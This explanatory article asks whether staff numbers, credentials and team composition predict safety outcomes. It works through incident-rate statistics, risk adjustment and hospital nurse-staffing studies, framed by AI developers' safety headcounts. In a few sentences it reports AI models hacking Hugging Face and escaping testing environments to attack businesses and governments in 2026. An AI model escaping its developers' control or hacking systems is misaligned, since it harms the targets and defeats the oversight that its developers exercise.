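# How staff qualifications and team composition relate to safety outcomes in organisations developing high-risk technologies

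## What do staff qualifications, team composition and safety outcomes mean, and why might they be linked?

Organisations that build or run high-risk technologies differ in how many people they employ for a given amount of work, what those people know, and how managers group them into teams. They also differ in how often their technology harms someone. Researchers in medicine, nuclear power, aviation and engineering have tried to find out whether these staffing differences predict harm. Some regulators already act as though they do. Canadian nuclear licences, for example, specify the number and qualifications of the people who must always be on site (Dolecki and McRobbie, 2011, *Minimum Staff Complement*).

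One current question is whether AI developers (companies that train and release general-purpose AI models) have fewer incidents if they employ more safety staff. The companies don't publish these headcounts, so the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her column, which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports an estimated 373 safety staff, 119 of them at Anthropic, among more than 11,000 employees across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

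Even a perfect headcount would show little by itself about whether staffing affects safety. Researchers would also need a record of each company's incidents, such as the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* attributes that hack to an AI model. Researchers would then need to measure how much risky activity each company carried out, and have a reason to think that the staff, rather than something else about the companies, made the difference.

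### Measuring the staff

Staffing level is the amount of qualified labour available for a given amount of work. On hospital wards, it is usually measured in nursing hours per patient-day. *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2024) matched staff rosters to 626,313 admissions on 185 wards in England and found an average of 5.29 hours from registered nurses and 2.93 hours from support staff per patient-day. For a ward of 20 patients, that means an average of between four and five registered nurses on duty.

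Credential mix is the share of staff who hold particular degrees, licences or grades. In the English data, registered nurses supplied about 61% of the nursing hours. Credential mix and total nursing hours can change independently. For example, a ward that replaces a registered nurse with an assistant changes its credential mix but keeps the same total hours.

Experience is harder to define because it can mean years in an occupation, in a role, or on a particular system. A pilot with 10,000 flying hours may be new to the aircraft they are flying. Rosters rarely record any of this, so researchers use proxies. Griffiths and colleagues used pay band, counting nurses in band 6 or above as senior. Pay band is a rough guide to experience because it also reflects how much responsibility a job carries.

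Training is the instruction and practice people receive for the work they do, and researchers measure it in hours, courses or simulator sessions. A credential shows that someone passed an examination, possibly long ago and on other equipment.

Team composition includes the members' credentials, experience and roles, whether they are permanent or temporary, and how long they have worked together. Averages can hide differences in composition. For example, mean experience is ten years both in a team of five engineers with ten years each and in a team of one engineer with thirty years and four with five.

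Safety staff are people whose main job is to find, reduce or monitor the risks of the organisation's technology. Their number depends heavily on who is counted. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included participants in bug-bounty schemes (which pay outsiders to report flaws) and fellows on temporary contracts. Anthropic still objected that the figure was too low, saying that people throughout the company work on safety.

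### Measuring the harm

An incident is an event in which a technology caused harm or broke a defined safety limit. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Counts of either mean little without the exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened, such as patient-days, flights or years of reactor operation. (Epidemiologists also use "exposure" to mean the suspected cause of a disease.) The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure.

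In an invented example, one hospital records 12 medication incidents in 4,000 patient-days and another records 20 in 10,000. The second has more incidents but a lower rate, 2 per 1,000 patient-days against 3. Dividing the first hospital's rate by the second's gives a rate ratio of 3 / 2 = 1.5, so the first hospital's rate is 50% higher. A rate ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

In some studies, investigators start from a set of accidents and pick a comparable set of uneventful cases. They cannot calculate a rate, because they do not know how much activity produced either set, but they can still compute an odds ratio. *Measures of Association*, a teaching text in epidemiology, gives the example of an imaginary population in which 100 of 2,000 people with a suspected cause fall ill, as do 80 of 8,000 people without it. The risks are 5% and 1%, so the risk ratio is 5.0. The odds are the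 number of ill people divided by the number of well people, or 100/1,900 and 80/7,920, and their ratio is 5.2. The two ratios are close because the illness is rare, and the gap is wider when the outcome is common. In a chickenpox outbreak from the same text, 18 of 152 vaccinated children fell ill, as did 3 of 7 unvaccinated children. The risk ratio is 0.28, while the odds ratio is 0.18. A reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a risk ratio will therefore overstate the effect when incidents are frequent.

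A hazard ratio compares two groups' risks of an event at any given moment, among those who have not yet had it, so it suits staffing that changes from day to day. In Griffiths and colleagues' model, each day on which registered-nurse hours fell below the ward's own average was associated with a hazard ratio for death of 1.079. The effects multiply, so a patient who had three such days would have a risk of death about 26% higher (1.079³ ≈ 1.26), at any given moment, than an otherwise similar patient who had none.

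All of these ratios are estimates, and a 95% confidence interval shows how precise they are. It is a range calculated so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For a rate ratio based on $a$ incidents in one group and $b$ in the other, a common approximation is to divide and multiply the ratio by

$$e^{1.96\sqrt{1/a + 1/b}}$$

Suppose two companies have equal exposure and record 10 incidents and 5. The rate ratio is 2, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 5.9. Because that range includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between the companies. With 100 incidents and 50, the ratio is still 2, but the interval narrows to between 1.4 and 2.8. The English hospital study included 31,885 deaths, and the interval for its hazard ratio of 1.08 is 1.07 to 1.09. A comparison of four AI developers with a handful of serious incidents each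 would be much closer to the example with 10 incidents and 5.

### Four ways staff could affect safety

People who understand how a system fails can recognise trouble early. If this knowledge improves safety, incident rates should fall as the share of staff who have it rises, even when total hours stay the same. Training should also help only with the hazards it covers, so reactor training should help with reactor faults but not with falls from ladders. The hospital data give this mixed support. After adjusting for low staffing, Griffiths and colleagues found no link between the share of registered nurses and deaths, which they note is at odds with most earlier research. Yet each 10% increase in the share of registered-nurse hours worked by temporary staff was associated with a risk of death about 2.3% higher. Temporary registered nurses hold the same registration as permanent ones. One explanation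 is that they know the ward less well, in which case local knowledge matters and counting credentials would not capture it.

A second possible link is time, because skilled people still make mistakes or arrive too late when there are too few of them for the work. Canadian nuclear regulators test for this directly. Plants identify the emergencies that demand the most from each work group and rehearse the response, and "time to complete a task" decides whether an action passes or fails. If time per task drives safety, incidents should rise on days when an organisation is short of people and fall again when it is not, even if staff credentials stay the same. Extra staff should stop helping once everyone has enough time. The finding on low-staffed days fits the first part of that prediction well, because it compares each ward with its own average. It is less clear when extra staff stop helping.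 The estimated harm grew when the threshold for "low" was set above the average, so ordinary staffing on those wards may not have been enough.

Checking stops some mistakes from causing harm, without reducing how many are made. WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) gives Robinson's example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. He argues that aviation has fail-safes for such mistakes and that AI developers do not yet have the equivalent. If one person misses 1 fault in 10 and a second, working independently, also misses 1 in 10, only 1 in 100 gets past both. That figure assumes independence, but two reviewers with the same training and blind spots may miss the same fault, and a junior reviewer may defer to a senior one. If checking works this way, the make-up of a team should matter more than its size, and recorded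 near misses can rise while incidents fall, because the checkers are catching more.

Finally, someone has to be able to stop unsafe work. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its seven crew in 2003, after foam struck the wing during launch, shows what can happen otherwise. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that this was not true in practice. The Board judged that the engineers who assessed the foam strike had the right expertise, but they had a vague charter and little direct connection to the managers who made the decisions. NASA's safety organisations also drew most of their money from the shuttle programme they were supposed to oversee. The Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility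 for cost or schedule, which alone could grant exemptions from technical standards.

If safety staff need authority to prevent incidents, their number alone will predict little. Having more of them should mean fewer incidents only where they can block a launch or a release and do not depend on the people they might block. Organisations that give safety staff this power should also have some record of work those staff stopped. The Columbia accident makes this mechanism plausible, but it is a single case studied afterwards, so it cannot show how many organisations with equally weak safety offices never had a disaster.

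### Why there might be no link

Staff qualifications may be the wrong thing to measure. In *To Err is Human*, Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson (2000) describe health workers as among the most educated people in any field, yet expect the same errors to recur unless working conditions change. Reason (2000) argues in *Human error* that the best people often make the worst mistakes, and that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is involved. His argument counts against blaming or replacing individuals, but it still allows that safety could depend on how many people managers employ and how they prepare them, because his list of conditions that provoke errors includes understaffing, fatigue and inexperience. Where the law requires everyone to hold the same licence, the licence may also be essential and still show no correlation with incidents, because there are no unlicensed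 workers to compare.

Procedures and automation can also reduce the effect of differences between people. During one of the Canadian rehearsals that Dolecki and McRobbie describe, staff could not complete a required action in time. The plant's owner reviewed the layout and changed the procedures, and the action could then be completed within the limit. Data on the roster alone would not have revealed the cause of the improvement. Where good procedures cover most situations, staff differences should matter mainly in the unusual ones.

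The way work is allocated can also distort comparisons. Suppose difficult cases produce 8 incidents per 1,000 under ordinary staff and 4 under the best staff, while easy cases produce 2 under ordinary staff. If managers give the difficult cases to the best staff, the raw figures show those staff with twice the incident rate of their colleagues, although they halve the rate on the cases they handle. Difficulty is a confounder here, meaning a factor that affects both staffing and safety. Removing the distortion takes risk adjustment, which means comparing organisations after allowing for how dangerous their work is. Comparisons can also mislead because of reverse causation, where incidents change staffing. For example, NASA created separate safety offices because Congress required it to after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967.

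### Operators and developers

Most of the evidence comes from organisations that operate a technology rather than develop it. Hospitals, airlines and power stations repeat similar tasks thousands of times, and usually record who was on duty and what happened next. Developers make far fewer design and release decisions, and the effects may appear years later in another organisation. These effects can include what Reason calls latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, builders and managers introduce and that lie dormant until an operator's mistake or a local fault triggers them.

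A developer's safety record is hard to interpret because accidents are often blamed on users. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on design and error, points out that investigations typically stop at the person who was using the system. Logs can also make the user appear to be at fault. If a badly designed device mishandles a user's attempt to correct a mistake, it may record the wrong value as the user's instruction, and the developer's design flaw is then counted in the statistics as operator error.

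Evidence from operators applies to developers only if the same mechanism operates in both. Nursing hours per patient-day, for instance, would need a counterpart such as reviewer hours per model release, and researchers would have to show that a shortage of reviewers does similar damage. They must also be able to trace an incident to the decision behind it and the people who made it. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a study of failed engineering projects, offers some support, reporting that investigators find similar causes for accidents in different industries. But similar causes do not imply that staffing has similar effects, and accident investigations seldom include organisations that had no accidents.

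NASA's managers treated the space shuttle as an operational vehicle when, in the view of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, it was still experimental. Engineers expected many anomalies on every flight, so the foam strikes stopped looking like warnings. When a product is still changing, qualifications earned on earlier versions may cover fewer of its hazards, and a long period without harm may be weaker evidence of safety than it would be at a mature plant.

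AI developers both design models and operate them, in tests and as public services. According to WBOI, the models that hacked businesses and governments in the summer of 2026 had escaped from testing environments. Those incidents arose while developers were running their own systems, which is closer to an operator's work. Findings about hours, supervision and checking are more likely to apply to that work than to decisions about how to train a model or when to release one.

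## How can incident rates be compared fairly between organisations?

A fair comparison of incident rates has to account for both the hours worked and the kind of work done. Suppose that two engineering organisations, A and B, record 12 and 6 incidents respectively in the same year (the organisations and all their figures, here and below, are invented). A's staff worked four times as many hours, so A had half as many incidents per hour as B. This lower rate does not show that A is safer, because the two organisations did different kinds of work.

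### Defining the incident and the exposure

Both organisations have to count the same thing, which takes some care even with deaths. England's Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), which the National Health Service publishes for each general hospital trust, covers deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge. Campbell, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Developing a summary hospital mortality index*, describe the 30 days as a compromise, because a shorter window ties deaths more closely to the hospital's care but misses more of the late effects. They also point out that hospitals with poor and isolated patients may find it harder to send elderly people home, which could disadvantage those hospitals when the 30 days start at discharge. If a patient passes through two hospitals, the death counts against the last one, even if the first made the mistake. An engineering organisation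 would have to settle similar questions, such as whether an accident counts against the contractor or the client.

Comparisons of incident rates can change with the measure of exposure used as the denominator. *Pilot Age and Accident Rates Report 3* (Broach, Joseph and Schroeder, 2003), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes earlier work by Guide and Gibson on accidents between 1982 and 1988. Accidents per 1,000 active pilots were highest in the youngest and oldest age groups. Accidents per 100,000 flight hours, which Guide and Gibson plotted for smaller commercial operators, hardly differed by age. Both patterns could be true of the same pilots if the youngest and oldest flew the most.

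Incident counts and exposure data must also cover the same people over the same period. Broach and colleagues took accidents from one federal database and estimated flying hours from pilots' medical examination records in another, then had to match the records. They recommended giving every pilot a single identifier across all aviation safety databases.

For organisations A and B, exposure is measured in hours worked. We assume that both define incidents in the same way and record them equally completely, although real organisations often do not.

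### From a rate to a model

Organisation A had 12 incidents in 4 million hours, or 3 per million. Organisation B had 6 in 1 million, so its rate is twice A's. Under the approximation given earlier, the standard error of the log rate ratio is $\sqrt{1/12 + 1/6} = 0.5$, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.75 to 5.3. The data are compatible with B's rate being anywhere from a quarter lower than A's to about five times as high.

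Poisson regression produces the same comparison in a form that can take in more variables. The Poisson distribution describes counts of events that occur independently at a steady average rate. For organisation $i$, the model is

$$\log \mu_i = \log h_i + \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the expected number of incidents, $h_i$ is the number of hours in millions, and $x_i$ is 0 for A and 1 for B. The offset, $\log h_i$, has no coefficient to estimate, so the model assumes that doubling the hours doubles the expected number of incidents. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the logarithm of A's rate, $\log 3 = 1.10$. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the logarithm of the rate ratio, $\log 2 = 0.69$. For B, the model gives $1 \times e^{1.10 + 0.69} = 6$ incidents in one million hours, which is twice A's rate.

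In a study of many organisations, $x_i$ could be the number of safety staff per 100 workers. A $\beta_1$ of −0.10 would then mean that each additional member of safety staff per 100 workers was associated with an incident rate about 10% lower, since $e^{-0.10} \approx 0.90$. Researchers can add terms for other factors they want to hold constant.

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. If B averages 6 incidents a year, its yearly count should therefore have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4. Real counts usually vary more than this, because organisations differ in ways nobody has measured and because one failure can set off several incidents. A Poisson model that ignores this extra variation, called overdispersion, gives confidence intervals that are too narrow.

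The negative binomial model deals with overdispersion by letting organisations' true rates vary around the rate the model predicts. The variance of an incident count becomes $\mu + \alpha\mu^2$, where $\alpha$ measures how much the true rates vary, and an $\alpha$ of 0 gives the Poisson model. If $\alpha$ is 0.25, the true rates have a standard deviation equal to half their mean. B's variance is then $6 + 0.25 \times 36 = 15$, and its standard deviation rises from 2.4 to 3.9. The interval for the comparison between A and B widens to about 0.4 to 11. Two counts are not enough to estimate $\alpha$, so researchers need data on many organisations or many periods.

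### Allowing for dangerous work

Across the industry, low-risk work produces 1 incident per million hours and high-risk work produces 8. Splitting each organisation's hours by type of work gives an expected number of incidents of $3.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 8 = 7.5$ for A and $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 8 = 6.25$ for B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk hours (millions) | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| High-risk hours (millions) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
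| Crude rate per million hours | 3 | 6 |
| Observed incidents | 12 | 6 |
| Expected incidents | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| Observed over expected | 1.6 | 0.96 |

A had 60% more incidents than an average organisation would have had doing the same work, while B had 4% fewer, so the order is now reversed. The equivalent adjustment in the Poisson model is to use the logarithm of expected incidents as the offset instead of the logarithm of hours. The ratio of B to A falls from 2 to 0.6, with an interval of about 0.23 to 1.6, so chance could explain the new order as easily as the old one.

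Reversals like this, known as Simpson's paradox, also occur in real data. Among the 36.5 million English hospital admissions that Campbell and colleagues analysed, women were less likely to die than men in every age group over 14, but their overall death rate was higher (4.5% against 4.2%) because more of the women were old.

Adjustment often shrinks the differences between organisations and changes which of them stand out. In *Explaining differences in English hospital death rates using routinely collected data*, crude death rates ranged fourfold across hospitals, from 3.4% to 13.6%. The standardised ratios (observed deaths over expected, multiplied by 100) ranged from 53 to 137, a factor of about 2.6. *Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance*, which compared hip-fracture care, found fewer hospitals with unusually high mortality after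 adjustment, but some hospitals became outliers only when the model accounted for differences between patients.

Observed-over-expected ratios can be misleading when compared with each other, because each one measures an organisation against the industry average for its own mix of work. Suppose A and B both matched the industry's rate on low-risk work and had twice its rate on high-risk work. A would have 11.5 incidents and a ratio of 1.53, while B would have 12.25 incidents and a ratio of 1.96. B would look worse, although the two were equally safe at each kind of work.

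Direct standardisation avoids this by applying each organisation's own rates to one common mix of work. If the common mix were the combined hours of A and B, both would have 4.75 incidents per million hours. But each organisation must then have done enough of every kind of work to yield a rate for it. *Direct risk standardisation*, which compared the methods in 146 English hospitals, reports that every hospital lacked patients with some combinations of characteristics. Two of the eight worst hospitals under the conventional direct method were not among the worst 40 under the paper's proposed new direct method. The new method's results closely matched SHMI, which is an observed-over-expected ratio, so the weakness of such ratios seems to have mattered little in those data.

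### How a risk model is built and tested

The example took the industry's rates of 1 and 8 as given. In practice, researchers have to estimate these rates, usually for many more than two categories. SHMI shows how this works.

Campbell and colleagues first sorted admissions into 138 groups by diagnosis, merging rare conditions so that most groups had at least about 200 deaths a year. Within each group they fitted a logistic regression, a model that turns a patient's characteristics into a probability of death. They then added up the probabilities of all the patients in a hospital. Three patients with risks of 2%, 10% and 30% contribute 0.42 expected deaths between them. If $O$ is the number of deaths that occurred and $p_j$ is the predicted risk of patient $j$,

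$$\text{SHMI} = \frac{O}{\sum_j p_j}$$

The current version has 144 diagnosis groups, each with a model built on three years of data, according to NHS England's *SHMI statistical model data* (2025). The models allow for age, gender, the method and month of admission, the year, and the Charlson index, a score for the other diseases a patient has. For newborns they also allow for birthweight.

A variable can predict death well and still not help to compare hospitals. If every hospital had the same share of patients over 80, adjusting for age would not change their relative positions. Campbell and colleagues therefore kept a variable only if it noticeably changed the hospitals' results. Adding the type of admission and the Charlson index to a model with age and sex raised the ratio by at least 5% for about 12 hospitals and lowered it by at least 5% for about 23. Although the deprivation of a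 patient's home area predicts death, they left it out because adding it changed no hospital's ratio by more than 5%.

One test of such a model is how well it ranks patients by risk. The C statistic measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The average score across diagnosis groups was 0.763 with age and sex alone and 0.830 with the two extra variables. The whole model, which also ranks patients across diagnoses, scored 0.911.

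Griffiths and colleagues used the SHMI risk score to adjust for differences between patients in their study of ward staffing. Before they added staffing data, their model had a C-index (the version of the C statistic for studies that follow people over time) of 0.854, which means that in about 85% of the pairs of patients it could compare, it gave the higher risk to the one who died sooner.

A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still predict the wrong number of deaths. Doubling every patient's predicted risk, for example, would double the expected deaths without changing the ranking. Researchers therefore also check calibration by comparing predicted with actual deaths among patients with similar predicted risks, such as those near 10%. A model should also work on data that weren't used to develop it. Campbell and colleagues developed theirs on admissions from 2007/8 and reached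 the same conclusions when they repeated the procedure for 2009/10. In 2007/8 the model accounted for 81% of the variation in crude death rates between trusts.

The remaining variation includes chance and every risk factor that the model leaves out, as well as differences in quality of care. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* uses the term "case-mix adjustment fallacy" for attributing all of this variation to quality. NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) describes a high value as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation, and warns against treating the gap between observed and expected deaths as a count of avoidable deaths. A modelling study by Girling, Hofer and colleagues (2012), *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality*, reaches the conclusion in its title.

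Risk models for incidents are much less developed than risk models for deaths. *Hospital performance comparison of inpatient fall rates* reports a 2021 search of a medical database that found 3,644 articles indexed under risk adjustment, only one of which was also indexed under accidental falls and hospitals. The researchers knew of no published risk-adjusted fall rates for acute hospitals, even though falls are easier to define than most incidents.

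### Comparing many organisations at once

When many organisations are compared, some will look dangerous by chance. To allow for this, Campbell and colleagues used a funnel plot, which shows each trust's ratio against its expected number of deaths. The limits around 1 narrow as the expected number grows, because chance affects the ratio less in large trusts. They widened the limits to allow for overdispersion. When estimating the overdispersion, they left out the most extreme 10% of trusts at each end, because a few truly unusual trusts would otherwise have widened the limits enough to fall inside them.

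NHS England reports that in the year to March 2026, 11 of 118 trusts had more deaths than expected and 8 had fewer. Seven of the 8 had also had fewer than expected the year before. Of the 11 with more deaths than expected, five had also been in that group the year before, but the other six had not. Luck alone would be unlikely to produce this much repetition across the two groups.

A multilevel model accounts for differences between organisations by adding a random effect, $u_i$, to the regression. This term raises or lowers each organisation's baseline risk, and the model estimates how much the effects vary. Griffiths and colleagues gave each ward a random effect and found a standard deviation of 1.205 on a logarithmic scale. Since $e^{1.205}$ is about 3.3, a ward one standard deviation above the average had over three times the average risk of death, even after the model adjusted for its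 patients' risk scores. Some of this gap probably reflects the type of ward, because the study included intensive care. The staffing results were similar when they used fixed effects, which estimate a separate baseline for every ward without assuming anything about how the baselines are distributed.

Random effects also help with small organisations. Imagine an organisation C with 0.5 expected incidents and 2 observed. Its ratio is 4, the worst in the industry, but one incident fewer would have halved it. A multilevel model pulls such estimates towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. In one common version, where true ratios average 1 and have variance $\alpha$, the estimate is

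$$\frac{O + 1/\alpha}{E + 1/\alpha}$$

where $O$ and $E$ are the observed and expected incidents. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, the model in effect adds 4 incidents to both numbers. C's ratio falls from 4 to 1.33, and A's falls only from 1.6 to 1.39. If C had recorded no incidents, its estimate would be 0.89 instead of a perfect 0.

These estimates are closer to the truth on average, but a small organisation that is dangerous will look ordinary until it has harmed more people. If small organisations also tend to have fewer qualified staff, shrinking their estimates towards the average for all organisations would hide part of the effect under study. A model that includes staffing instead shrinks each organisation's estimate towards the average for organisations with similar staffing.

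Organisation-level data can also mislead about what happens inside organisations. Suppose a senior engineer is present for 2 million of A's 4 million hours. A has 4 incidents in those hours and 8 in the rest, which is 2 per million hours with a senior engineer and 4 per million without. At B, a senior engineer is present for 0.8 million of the 1 million hours. B has 4 incidents in those hours and 2 in the rest, which is 5 per million with a senior engineer and 10 per million without. In both organisations the incident rate is half as high when a senior engineer is present. But an analyst with only the totals would see that B has senior cover for more of its hours than A (80% against 50%) and twice the incident rate, and might conclude that senior engineers cause incidents.

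This mistake, inferring a relationship between individuals or teams from a relationship between groups, is called the ecological fallacy. Studies of mortality ratios risk it when they use one figure per hospital. For instance, *A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality using systems-based factors* relates trusts' SHMI values to measures such as intensive-care beds per admission, but such data cannot show whether the patients who died were the ones who lacked a bed. Linking each shift's staff to that shift's incidents largely avoids the problem. A multilevel model can then separate the effect of a team's own staffing from that of its organisation's average staffing.

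### Adjusting for something that staffing changes

Over-adjustment happens when a risk model includes something that the staff themselves change, and it can make a comparison less fair. Suppose B hires experienced planners, who find low-risk ways to do 0.5 million of its 0.75 million hours of high-risk work. B's expected incidents fall from 6.25 to 2.75. If its crews are as careful as before, its observed incidents fall from 6 to about 2.6, so the ratio of observed to expected incidents stays at 0.96. The planners have prevented more than half of B's incidents, but the ratio does not reflect this.

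Hospital data have the same problem. A patient who develops a serious infection on a short-staffed ward may have an extra diagnosis on their record. If the risk model treats that diagnosis as an illness the patient arrived with, it raises the expected risk of death and hides some of the harm. Campbell and colleagues acknowledged that English hospital records did not separate conditions present on admission from those acquired later. Griffiths and colleagues relied on the SHMI risk score, so their estimates of the harm from low staffing may be somewhat too small.

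To keep comparisons fair, analysts usually adjust only for factors that were fixed before staff could affect them. For a US measure of severe complications in childbirth, Quality Reporting Center (2026) lists 34 conditions present on admission, including two vital signs and two laboratory results from the patient's arrival. Its criteria also require risk factors to be outside the hospital's control. In *Measuring and explaining mortality in Dutch hospitals*, Heijink, Koolman and colleagues (2008) first adjusted for differences between patients, then looked separately at how the adjusted mortality ratios related to factors that hospitals could influence and those they could not.

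In engineering, it is harder to decide which differences between organisations to adjust for. The type of plant an organisation takes on is usually settled before its crews start work, but the number of high-risk hours may depend on how well the crews plan. A researcher who wants to measure the whole effect of staffing should therefore adjust for plant type but not for high-risk hours. Adjusting for both shows only whether staffing makes a given hour of high-risk work safer.

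### Risk factors recorded differently

Adjustment also assumes that a risk factor is related to risk in the same way in every organisation. Jon Nicholl, a health-services researcher, pointed out that when this assumption is wrong, adjusted figures can give a less fair comparison than crude ones. Making this assumption wrongly is known as the constant risk fallacy.

Risk adjustment can make a comparison less fair when organisations record risk factors differently. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals that have identical patients and identical care. Each admits 7,000 patients, of whom 1,500 die. The first records patients' other illnesses correctly, so the model predicts 1,500 deaths and the hospital's mortality ratio (actual deaths as a percentage of predicted deaths)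 is 100. The second leaves many illnesses off the record, which makes its patients look healthier than they are. The model predicts only 743 deaths, and the ratio is 202. Adjustment therefore makes the second hospital look twice as dangerous as the first, although the crude death rates correctly showed no difference.

The fallacy can arise even when every record is accurate. Emergency patients are usually sicker than others, so risk models predict more deaths among them. But some hospitals admit many people with minor problems as emergencies. The models then predict too many deaths at those hospitals, which makes the hospitals look safer than they are.

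Mohammed and colleagues looked for both problems in four hospitals in the English West Midlands, using an older mortality ratio from the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London. They used each patient's predicted risk from the national model as an offset, then tested whether each risk factor's relationship with death varied between hospitals. It did not vary for sex or deprivation, and varied very little for age. It did vary for emergency admission, which carried odds of death 38% to 355% higher than the national model had allowed for, across all four hospitals and all three periods. The share of emergency patients who went home or died on the day they arrived ranged from about 10% to 20%, which suggests that the hospitals had different admission policies. The Charlson index's relationship with death also varied between hospitals at first, but the differences shrank as all four recorded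 more diagnoses per patient, as one would expect if poor recording had caused them.

The test alone cannot show why a risk factor has a stronger link with death in one hospital than in others. The hospital might also be treating patients with that risk factor badly, in which case its ratio should be high. Choosing between the explanations takes what Mohammed and colleagues call "detective work", such as their checks on recording and admission policies.

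Researchers disagree about how much bias results in practice. A published reply, *Monitoring mortality*, accepts that poor coding affects the ratios but argues that the size of the effect is what matters, and calls the two-hospital illustration an extreme case based on artificial data. That is a fair criticism of the factor of two, but it does not address the findings from the four real hospitals. Four hospitals are still too few to show how widespread the problem is. Campbell and colleagues could not run the same test on SHMI because they had fitted a separate model for each diagnosis, none of which included the hospital.

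Differences in how trusts record data can still distort comparisons. Some trusts have begun to record same-day emergency patients in a different dataset from other admissions, and NHS England warns that this may raise their SHMI values. HSJ's *Counting confusion sparks artificial spike in mortality scores* cites senior sources who say that some hospitals' scores have already risen artificially. A likely reason is that same-day patients die less often than the model predicts for emergency patients in general, so removing them reduces expected deaths more than actual deaths. NHS England also advised caution over the 2026 values of nine trusts with many invalid diagnosis codes.

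One remedy is to use risk factors that do not depend on local habits. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* describes a model built on routine blood results and a standard score for vital signs. One hospital might record an unconscious stroke patient's diagnosis as stroke and another as fainting, but the patient's blood results should be much the same in both. To identify risk factors that are vulnerable to local habits, Mohammed and colleagues suggest asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital.

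The same question applies to A and B. Suppose A's managers labelled as low-risk 0.75 million hours that B's managers would have called high-risk. By B's standard, A did 1.25 million high-risk hours, and its expected number of incidents would be 12.75, not 7.5. Its ratio would fall from 1.6 to 0.94, just below B's 0.96, and the order would reverse again. A researcher could check for this by having the same assessors classify a sample of hours from both organisations, without telling them which organisation each hour came from.

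## What do hospitals show about nurse numbers and qualifications?

Hospitals are the best-studied case of whether staffing affects safety. Many hospitals do similar work (Pennsylvania alone had 210 adult general hospitals in 1999), and enough of their patients die for researchers to compare death rates. Wards also keep rosters, which researchers can match with patient records to count the nurses on duty each day of a patient's stay.

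Most hospital deaths are not incidents, because the illness would have been fatal with any number of nurses. Researchers therefore look for deaths beyond those that patients' ages and illnesses predict, using the kind of risk adjustment behind SHMI. One advantage of studying deaths is that they are recorded however busy the ward is, whereas a nurse with too many patients might not report a medication error.

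### Comparisons between hospitals

The early studies compared whole hospitals at one point in time. For *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (2002), Aiken, Clarke and colleagues sent a questionnaire to a random half of Pennsylvania's registered nurses, and 52% replied. The 10,184 who worked in hospitals reported how many patients they had looked after on their last shift. The researchers averaged the answers for each hospital and compared the averages with death rates among 232,342 surgical patients in 168 hospitals.

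Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death within 30 days (odds ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.12). This estimate is adjusted for 133 patient variables and for each hospital's size, teaching status and technology. With eight patients per nurse instead of four, the odds would be 1.31 times as high (1.07⁴). If 20 of every 1,000 patients died at the lower workload, about 26 would die at the higher one.

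Among the 53,813 patients who had a major complication, the odds of death were also 7% higher for each additional patient per nurse. This suggests that the extra deaths came mainly from failing to save patients who had complications, rather than from more patients having them. It fits the idea that overstretched nurses notice problems too late.

A year later the team used the same hospitals and patients to study nurses' education, in *Educational Levels of Hospital Nurses and Surgical Patient Mortality* (Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, 2003). All registered nurses in the United States pass the same licensing examination, but they can qualify to take it with a diploma, an associate's degree or a bachelor's degree. The share of nurses with at least a bachelor's degree ranged from 0 to 77% across the hospitals, according to *Quality of Care/Patient Safety*, a US government summary of the research.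 A share ten percentage points higher was associated with a 5% lower likelihood of death, after adjustment for workload, nurses' experience and whether the surgeon was board certified. Nurses' length of experience did not predict deaths, according to *Surgical patients are at lower risk of death* (2004), a journal commentary on the study.

*Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison using data on 422,730 surgical patients aged 50 or over in 300 hospitals and a survey of 26,516 nurses. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death (odds ratio 1.068, interval 1.031 to 1.106). Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of nurses with degrees was associated with 7% lower odds (0.929, interval 0.886 to 0.973). By these estimates, a hospital with six patients per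 nurse and 60% of nurses with degrees would have almost 30% lower mortality than one with eight patients per nurse and 30% with degrees (0.929³ / 1.068² ≈ 0.70).

The reliability of these European results depends heavily on how well the researchers adjusted for other factors. In simpler models that allowed only for differences between countries, neither workload nor education was linked to deaths (odds ratios of 1.005 and 1.000). The links appeared when the researchers entered both factors together and adjusted for the patients' illnesses and the hospitals' characteristics. A plausible reason is that well-staffed hospitals take sicker patients, which would hide the benefit in the simpler models.

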